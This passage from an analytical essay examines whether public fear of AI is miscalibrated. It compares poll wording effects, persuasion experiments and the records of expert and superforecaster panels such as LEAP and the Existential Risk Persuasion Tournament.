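The charge that the public is irrationally afraid of AI is too vague to check with these tests. A critic needs to specify which claim the public misjudges, what benchmark its judgment is compared with, whether that judgment is too high or too low, and by how much.

Surveys often leave unclear what people fear about AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) criticises studies for this reason when they ask people only how risky AI is. A person who calls AI in the courts risky may be thinking of errors that convict innocent people, of discrimination, or of judgments made without empathy. Researchers can count wrongful convictions, but a lack of empathy is more a reason to object to the system than a prediction about it.

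With the four parts filled in, the charge might be that in mid-2026 the public's median estimate of the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 was 27 percentage points too low, compared with the median expert's. A defender of the public can then question the experts' record, the wording of the question or the use of medians, and both sides know which outcomes would count as evidence.

The gap needs a unit, since 27 percentage points may sound larger or smaller than the same gap expressed another way. The experts' probability is 1.8 times the public's, their yearly rate is 2.2 times as high, and their odds are 3 times as high. Percentage points can be especially misleading for very small risks. An estimate of 1% for a one-in-a-million danger is less than one point too high, but it is 10,000 times the actual risk.

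Whether an error of that size matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an event that costs $100 billion. If the safeguard costs $5 billion, it is worth having at any probability above 5%, so it is justified under both the public's estimate of 35% and the experts' estimate of 62%. If it costs $50 billion, the threshold is 50%, and a government using the public's estimate would reject a safeguard that is justified under the experts' estimate.

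## Do stated fears hold up when the question changes or people learn more?

The public's estimate of a 35% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 came from one question, which defined the harm, set a deadline and required a number. Pollsters have asked about AI in many other ways, and how much fear they find depends on how they ask. If people's answers change with the wording, they may have no settled estimate for a critic to call too high or too low. But changing an answer after learning something may be a sign of good sense.

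### Worry and probability

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38% of 1,397 American adults were very concerned about AI and 42% were somewhat concerned. In September, 38% were again very concerned when asked about a threat to human survival. The match is a little suspicious because concern about AI in general covers scams, lost jobs and everything else people dislike about the technology, while extinction is one extreme outcome. People who say they are "very concerned" may be expressing their attitude to AI as a whole more than a judgment about a particular danger. But the polls were six months apart, and the match could be a coincidence.

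People can be both excited and concerned about AI. In the March poll, 35% of adults were excited and 80% were concerned, so at least 15% were both. When Pew asks people to compare their excitement with their concern, about half say they are more concerned than excited. Both results could come from the same population on the same day.

Polls that ask for a probability can also make the public seem calm or alarmed, depending on which summary figure is quoted. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities described an earlier American poll on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and the median was about 15%. A hundred people could produce both figures if, for example, twenty answered 1%, thirty gave scattered figures up to 15%, and fifty gave scattered figures above that.

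Some of the high answers may not be estimates, because people sometimes write 50% to mean that they have no idea. Suppose 30 out of 100 people do this and the other 70 give real estimates, all below 50%. The group's median is then roughly the 50th lowest of the 70 real estimates, which is higher than about 70% of them.

Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and Mandel concluded that experts and the public agree. If he had used the 15% median instead of the 2%, the public's estimate would have been five times the experts'. The survey included only college graduates, which may explain some of the difference between the two polls.

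The format of the answer can matter more than the sample. In a 2023 survey, changing the format lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from about 5% to about one in 15 million. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since a format that invites tiny numbers may pull down the answer of someone who did mean 5%. The two figures would justify very different spending on safety, and neither shows what people would act on.

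### Naming the danger

Pollsters can raise stated concern by mentioning specific dangers. In September 2025, the American campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of the adults surveyed, 63% answered yes, 17% answered no, and 20% were unsure. Anyone who thinks such misuse is possible at all should answer yes, so the 63% is weak evidence of how likely people think it is.

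Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to produce high figures, because many people agree with whatever statement they hear, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. The best-known statement on AI, from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with it in a national poll in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents could agree without choosing which other priority should give way.

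Fewer people name AI as an extinction risk when the question doesn't suggest it. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI. In 2023, when YouGov showed people a list of possible causes, 17% picked AI. The gap between these figures understates the effect of the list, because most people in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote down three causes, while YouGov's respondents chose only about two. The extra answers should have raised the share for every cause, and climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%.

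Rethink Priorities offered two possible explanations. People may not think of AI until someone suggests it and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. The list measures their beliefs better if they are keeping quiet, but if the idea is new to them, some of the 17% formed their opinion while reading the question. The ranking was steadier than the percentages, with AI below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and objects from space in both polls. Comparisons between dangers may therefore be a better guide to public belief than the level of worry about any one danger.

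People can also react differently to the name of a risk and to a situation that contains it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, most of them in computer or data science. They first rated their concern about named risks on a scale of 1 to 5, then rated the risk of ten AI applications whose descriptions mentioned no danger.

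| Risk | Concern when named | Application described | Perceived risk of the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant that learns habits | 3.14 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.45 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Factory automation | 2.82 |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | Assistant that manages daily tasks | 2.38 |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | Learning platform that adapts to the student | 2.43 |
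| Bias | 3.37 | Service that ranks job applicants | 3.10 |

Students' ratings averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. The difference was statistically significant for every risk except bias. Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the risks by name but fail to notice them in practice. But the lower ratings may be reasonable. "Privacy" also covers stolen medical records and government surveillance, so a person can fear it greatly and still think one smart-home gadget is fairly harmless. To show which rating is mistaken, a researcher would need to know how often such gadgets do harm.

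The students rated their concern about "general AI risks" at only 2.99, lower than for any of the eleven specific risks, even though the general category includes them all. Concern is not a probability, so this isn't strictly a contradiction, but it is harder to defend. It resembles the experiment in which students and mechanics underrated the car faults that a diagram had left out. People seem to respond to the dangers they are shown, so a pollster who lists many will probably find more fear than one who lists none.

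### Undecided people and other priorities

Comparisons between polls can depend on how many people give no opinion. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in respondents' daily lives, and 53% said harm while 13% gave no answer. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving about 1%. The questions differ, but the apparent four-point rise in pessimism becomes a three-point fall, from 61% to 58%, when only people who gave an opinion are counted. Some pollsters avoid this confusion by reporting the undecided separately, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did in its summer survey of 1,320 American adults.

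In Quinnipiac University Poll's March 2026 survey, people who felt they knew little about AI were more often undecided, but they were not clearly less pessimistic.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Expect more harm than good | No opinion on harm or good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 54% | 5% |
| A good amount | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Just some | 35% | 55% | 13% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 61% | 17% |

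Self-rated knowledge seems to go with stronger feeling about AI, but not with a different forecast. Someone could use the first column to argue that knowledge makes people more afraid and the second to argue that it makes them less afraid. The differences in the first column are too large to be chance, but those in the second could easily be chance, since only about 200 people claimed to know a great deal.

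Americans rarely name AI as a national problem when nobody prompts them. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, people describe the country's biggest problem in their own words and can give more than one answer. The category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Some fear of AI may be included in other answers, but unemployment and jobs drew only 1%.

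This low ranking is strange given voters' answers about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to make AI a top issue, at about one in 13 compared with one in 18.

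Many of the 27% may have been expressing dislike of AI without literally forecasting extinction. If so, the figure overstates what people believe, which supports the critics. But the claim that people don't care goes further than the evidence. A voter who expects a catastrophe in 2090 may still vote based on this year's rent, and one who sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to make it a voting issue. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. People also back safety measures when the question mentions a drawback. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

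### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Comparing answers to the same question over time removes most of the effect of wording. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |
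| Harm, as a share of those with an opinion | 54% | 62% | 61% |

The sampling error on the first change is about four or five points either way, so the 11-point rise is real. The two-point fall afterwards could be due to chance. Part of the rise came from undecided people forming an opinion. If the 7% who left that group had split like those who already had an opinion, they would have added about four points to the harm figure. The other seven points reflect people who became more pessimistic.

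Better-off people account for much of the change. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 59% of adults in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in April 2025, and 60% did in March 2026. Over the same period, the share rose from 30% to 41% among households earning over $200,000, and from 36% to 51% among college graduates. The groups are small enough that these figures could be off by several points, but they suggest that richer and more educated Americans moved towards a view that poorer ones already held.

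A change in a question's wording can look like a change in opinion. In 2025, 59% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm for "medical advances", and 24% expected more harm. In 2026, Quinnipiac asked instead about "health care", which includes insurers and waiting rooms as well as cures, and 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. The share expecting more harm rose 21 points, compared with 11 for daily life and 10 for education. If medicine had followed the same trend as those two, about half of its rise would come from the new wording.

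The cause of the real rise is less clear. People used AI more during those eleven months, and the share who had researched something with it grew from 37% to 51%. But the share who trusted its information most of the time or more barely changed, from 22% to 21%, and in both years 21% felt that AI affected their daily lives a lot. So the rise in pessimism did not come from growing distrust of AI's answers or from people feeling a bigger effect on their own lives.

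Expectations about work did change. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar shift, with 27% of workers worried about this in Gallup's latest survey, seven points more than a year earlier. People can consistently fear more for the job market than for their own jobs. If AI removed one job in ten, the 70% who expected fewer opportunities would be right, and so would most workers who expected to keep their jobs.

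Companies' spending plans gave people some reason to expect a larger effect from AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that four technology firms planned to spend a combined $650 billion. In the March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. People surprised by the speed of a technology should revise their forecasts, but faster progress could bring more benefits as well as more harm.

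General gloom about the economy could also explain the growing pessimism about AI, but it fits the evidence less well. Gallup found that 39% of Americans named an economic issue as the country's top problem in April 2025, compared with 32% in March 2026 and 31% in September. That share was falling or flat while pessimism about AI rose. This check is imperfect because Gallup also described economic confidence in 2026 as the weakest since 2022.

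The most dramatic warnings came after the harm figure had risen. The September poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and its chief executive's call for a slowdown, yet the figure stayed about where it had been in March. This is limited evidence that people's expectations don't simply follow the headlines, because warnings about extinction give people little reason to change a forecast about daily life, and Quinnipiac had no earlier result for its question on human survival. With only three polls, nobody can tell in which month the earlier rise took place or tie it to a particular event.

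### Headlines, a lecture and a changed estimate

Experiments can show how information affects a fear because researchers decide who receives it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

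The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. So the complaint that such headlines distract from present harms was wrong, at least over the length of a survey. But the increase in worry is a reason to doubt that the concern is well calibrated, because a headline contains very little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Some participants may have learned for the first time that serious people worry about catastrophe, which is weak evidence. Others may just have been reminded of the danger.

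Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares surveyed attendees before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people came to the event, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In the same anonymous survey each time, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

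Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved further, from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%, even though 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
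|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect roughly this pattern if people were responding to the arguments, because an argument people already know gives them no new evidence. The expert row is based on two people. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, which is harder to justify after an hour on a subject where specialists disagree.

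The 50% starting point can't be taken as the public's view, because these people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% on a similar question without the condition about unimpeded companies. Another 40 attendees answered only the first survey, and if the unpersuaded were more likely to leave, the reported average rise is too high. The study had no comparison group, and Soares, whose argument it tested, is an author.

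Even with a perfect sample, the direction of the change would raise a question. A person with a calibrated estimate cannot predict which way, on balance, new evidence will move it. If she knew that a talk would take her from 50% to 60%, she would already have a reason to say 60%. Her present estimate must equal the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She might, for example, expect an 80% chance of rising to 55% and a 20% chance of falling to 30%:

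0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%.

The 29 increases and 6 decreases might mean that the audience had underestimated the danger, or that it was too easily persuaded. But all 89 people heard the same conversation, so their answers amount to a single test. The same audience might have become less concerned after hearing a good sceptic. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many speakers on both sides.

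### What movement proves about the earlier view

*Deliberative polls* are meant to avoid one-sided persuasion. The organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a forum for Meta on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually smaller and longer, and it produces recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents chosen by lot, who met over three weekends and wrote proposals on AI policy.

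These are better ways than a one-off survey to find out what people want after careful thought. They are less useful for testing a fear, because both were about rules and policies more than the chance of a harm. A participant who ends up favouring stricter rules may have raised her estimate of the danger, or she may have kept the same estimate but heard from someone it would hurt more than her.

If researchers did ask for probabilities before and after a balanced briefing, and everyone's answers changed, that would not show that the earlier answers were biased. Dev, the neighbour who gave a 28% chance to each of 50 harms, was calibrated but could not tell a far-fetched harm from a plausible one. If he learned to tell them apart, he would lower his estimates for the 20 far-fetched harms to 10% and raise those for the 30 plausible ones to 40%, but his average would still be 28%. Ben, who had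 given the far-fetched harms 30% and the plausible ones 70%, would lower all 50 estimates after the same lesson, and his average would fall from 54% to 28%.

If people were merely uninformed, learning more should therefore raise their concern about some harms and lower it about others. If they were too fearful, it should lower their concern about most harms. Testing this requires asking about many unrelated harms, but the Harvard survey covered only one. It also requires a follow-up some months later, because a change that fades within a week may be due more to the circumstances of the study than to the evidence.

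The result of this test depends most on the briefing. People who read materials written by AI experts will probably move towards the experts' estimates, whether or not those are accurate.

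## Are experts accurate enough to be the benchmark?

Moving people towards the experts' estimates corrects a fear only if the experts are right. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Some were superforecasters, and others were *domain experts*, people with specialist knowledge of one of the threats. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025.

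### What the tournament found

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that later occurred. Three of these results are scores on standard AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
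|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. If the results had been independent, all four together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But rapid improvement in language models, the programs behind chatbots, probably contributed to all four results, so the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to what a single question would give, a factor of between two and four.

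The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on these two climate questions. Across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

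Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This gap is much larger than any between the expert groups, and it is the strongest evidence that experts forecast better than lay people.

However, an overall accuracy score does not show whether the public was too fearful. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Under a common scoring rule, the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 20% to an event that doesn't happen has a penalty of 0.04, and someone who gives 1% has a penalty of 0.0001. Lay people who write 20% to mean "unlikely" would lose a lot of accuracy on these questions, and this would be a real error towards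 alarm. But underestimating AI's progress, an error towards calm, would also lower their accuracy.

Individual forecasters, including the experts, also did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule must have done badly on AI test scores and made up for it on questions where little happened. A forecaster can therefore score well in quiet years without knowing much about when they will end. The no-change rule would be a poor guide to danger because it never predicts anything new.

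The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, though it still did not beat the trend rule. A critic of public fear should therefore cite a group's median rather than one eminent scientist. Public opinion should also be judged by its median. The 1.82 figure describes individuals, and some of their errors may cancel out in a poll's median, but errors that most people share will not.

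### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

So far, accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions has not shown whose views on catastrophe deserve trust, as its designers had hoped it would. Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about long-run risks, and all the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of those risks were close to zero.

Forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk may be unrelated, because predicting the price of hydrogen and predicting the end of civilisation may be different skills. Or the test may have been too weak, since scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which makes real correlations harder to detect. If only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which a study of 169 people could easily miss. Either way, a critic cannot yet dismiss a high estimate of AI risk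 on the grounds that good forecasters give lower ones.

Short-run questions may do more to settle disputes about the speed of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on AI tests than those who expected it later. Test results can therefore count for or against the view that human-level AI will arrive that soon. The link is loose, though. Some people expect rapid gains on tests but still think human-level AI is decades away, because they believe the tests measure the wrong things.

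More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99 against 0.91).

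### Forecasts of progress since 2025

The institute designed LEAP, its repeated survey, to avoid some weaknesses of earlier polls of AI researchers. It specifies in advance how it will decide the answer to each question, and some questions have deadlines only months away. Participants can win prizes for accuracy and must explain their forecasts in writing. As experts, Murphy and colleagues recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had shown unusual commitment in the institute's earlier studies. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median member of the public spent 29, so the public's answers are more considered than those in an ordinary poll.

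The public expects slower progress than the experts on most questions. FrontierMath in the table is a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They use a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

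| Median forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Longest software task AI can do by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 |

Lack of forecasting skill does not seem to explain why the public expects slower AI progress. When Murphy and colleagues compared lay participants who had been accurate in other studies with those who had not, neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

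The software forecasts were the first to look too low. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only about 20 minutes short of the experts' median.

The forecasts for later dates look even more cautious. The median expert expected more than one doubling in the last eight months of 2026, then only about 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 hours to 8 hours, in the following four years. The public's medians imply 1.4 doublings in eleven years. Progress could slow that sharply, and the jump in May came from a single model. But the forecasts depend on a slowdown that had not begun when people made them.

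Experts have been revising their forecasts towards faster change. Twice between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked the same people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Their forecasts of AGI are less reassuring about whether experts learn. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. They could not tell whether the researchers had learned from events or were keeping to an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. In 2026 LEAP's median expert, assuming that AGI comes this century, put it in 2050. The later two dates were each 24 years away when the experts gave them, and a forecast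 that stays the same distance away year after year provides little information. The dates are not fully comparable, though, because LEAP's definition is strict. It requires the AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81%, and a quarter gave one below 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the medians for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

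AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

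The forecast of 20% by 2030 looks too low as a forecast about AI, though a single event can't prove it. It may still turn out well on the question LEAP asked, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029. The institute announced its decision on the one earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after publication, and a gap that long would push this decision past 2030. The Riemann proof may take longer still, because Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

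The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, defends the "unhurried nature" of the process. So the official answer for 2030 could be "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. He gave 40% for 2030 and guessed that the rule might explain why the other forecasters were lower. A median of 20% doesn't show how many experts doubted that AI could solve a problem and how many expected the prize process to take too long.

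Another LEAP question has already had a near miss of this kind. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models had already been released.

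These cases all concern what AI can do or how governments respond to it. Many public fears depend instead on how widely people use AI, and experts may have made the opposite mistake there by expecting it to spread too quickly. Mayland argued that AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies run into factory limits and local rules. He expected driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. If he is right, experts could be underestimating AI's progress in software while overestimating its effect on driving jobs, as they overestimated hydrogen.

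### A question that meant three things

The first LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cancer cures. But LEAP had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, not how likely the scenario was. A reader's complaint revealed the error, and titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

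Suppose a panellist thinks that, if progress is rapid, 85% of the panel will say so, and that if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. If she gives rapid progress a probability *p*, the share she should expect to choose "rapid" is

0.85*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*).

If she answers 23%, then *p* is about 5%. But if she thinks the panel will be unanimous and right, the same answer means that *p* is 23%. We can't tell from her answer alone which she believes, and one probability is almost five times the other. Many respondents probably also misread the question, since it was more than three pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel has admitted that he did.

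The institute corrected its wording to refer to the share of panellists who will choose "rapid". It defended the design by saying that a prediction about the panel can be scored in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the error did not greatly affect its five main findings, and titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18. But specialists in survey design made the mistake, and it concerned the number most people would quote from the report. Critics who compare the public with "what experts believe" should check what the experts were asked.

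### How expected progress changes expected risk

The experts' forecasts of progress matter for public fear because their estimates of catastrophe depend on them. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Without either assumption the median was 2%. Ignoring the scenarios in between, an expert who gave the rapid scenario a weight *w* would reach 2% if

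1% × (1 − *w*) + 5% × *w* = 2%,

which makes *w* 25%. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, so this is a rough guide. An expert who kept the same two conditional estimates but had come to think rapid progress 60% likely would give 3.4%.

Recent errors in forecasting AI progress have mostly been underestimates. If the experts correct for this, their own reasoning should lead them to raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and a member of the public who gave 4% in June 2026 would look less alarmist by December. But there are reasons not to raise them far. The rapid scenario requires AI to match the best people at physical tasks as well as solve mathematics problems. Some LEAP forecasters also expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

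### Two panels and two meanings of catastrophe

MIT used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Its 272 experts included corporate risk managers, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. They answered over three rounds in late 2025, and the study appeared in June 2026. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, assuming that companies and governments added no further safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

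These figures imply a high chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes occurs. That chance is at least 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one. If the risks were independent, 18 risks at 10% each would give a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks surely overlap, since the same powerful system could appear under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the total is somewhere between 21.5% and 85%.

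LEAP's 0.3% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is far lower than MIT's, largely because LEAP defines catastrophe more strictly. A second gap is harder to explain by definitions. The median answers of LEAP's experts imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of a major harm event, meaning one with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Any single event that met MIT's threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, would also count as a major harm event. Yet MIT's experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe from one category of risk alone than LEAP's experts gave to major harm events of every kind.

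Part of the answer may be that MIT also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, which someone can think quite likely without expecting anyone to die. Harm can also build up without any single event. For example, five years of American cybercrime losses at the 2025 rate would exceed $100 billion. An expert who added up losses from AI-assisted fraud in this way could reach MIT's threshold, while LEAP would count none of them.

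The rest of the gap may come from MIT's use of averages or from the people each study recruited. Whatever the cause, someone who gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2030 is in line with MIT's experts but more than 30 times above LEAP's, so two respectable panels support opposite conclusions about whether her concern is calibrated. If a poll question says only "catastrophe", we also can't tell which definition she had in mind.

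### Who answers and who pays

Experts choose whether to take part in surveys. Murphy and colleagues listed 4,013 eligible people in the four fields, and 280 of them, about 7%, had completed at least one survey. Of the people who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

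The researchers corrected for this by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups, and their main results barely changed. But this corrects only for the traits they measured, so it can't help if the people who accept an invitation to forecast AI are more excited or more worried than colleagues of the same age, field and affiliation.

Who ends up on a panel affects its average more than its median. Suppose everyone with ties to Effective Altruism gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and everyone else gives it 1%. With 28% of the panel in the first group, the average is 6.3%, and with 14% it is 3.7%. The median is 1% either way. Selection therefore probably hasn't shifted LEAP's reported medians much, but it could have raised MIT's averages if its panel attracted people who had gone into AI risk because they were already worried.

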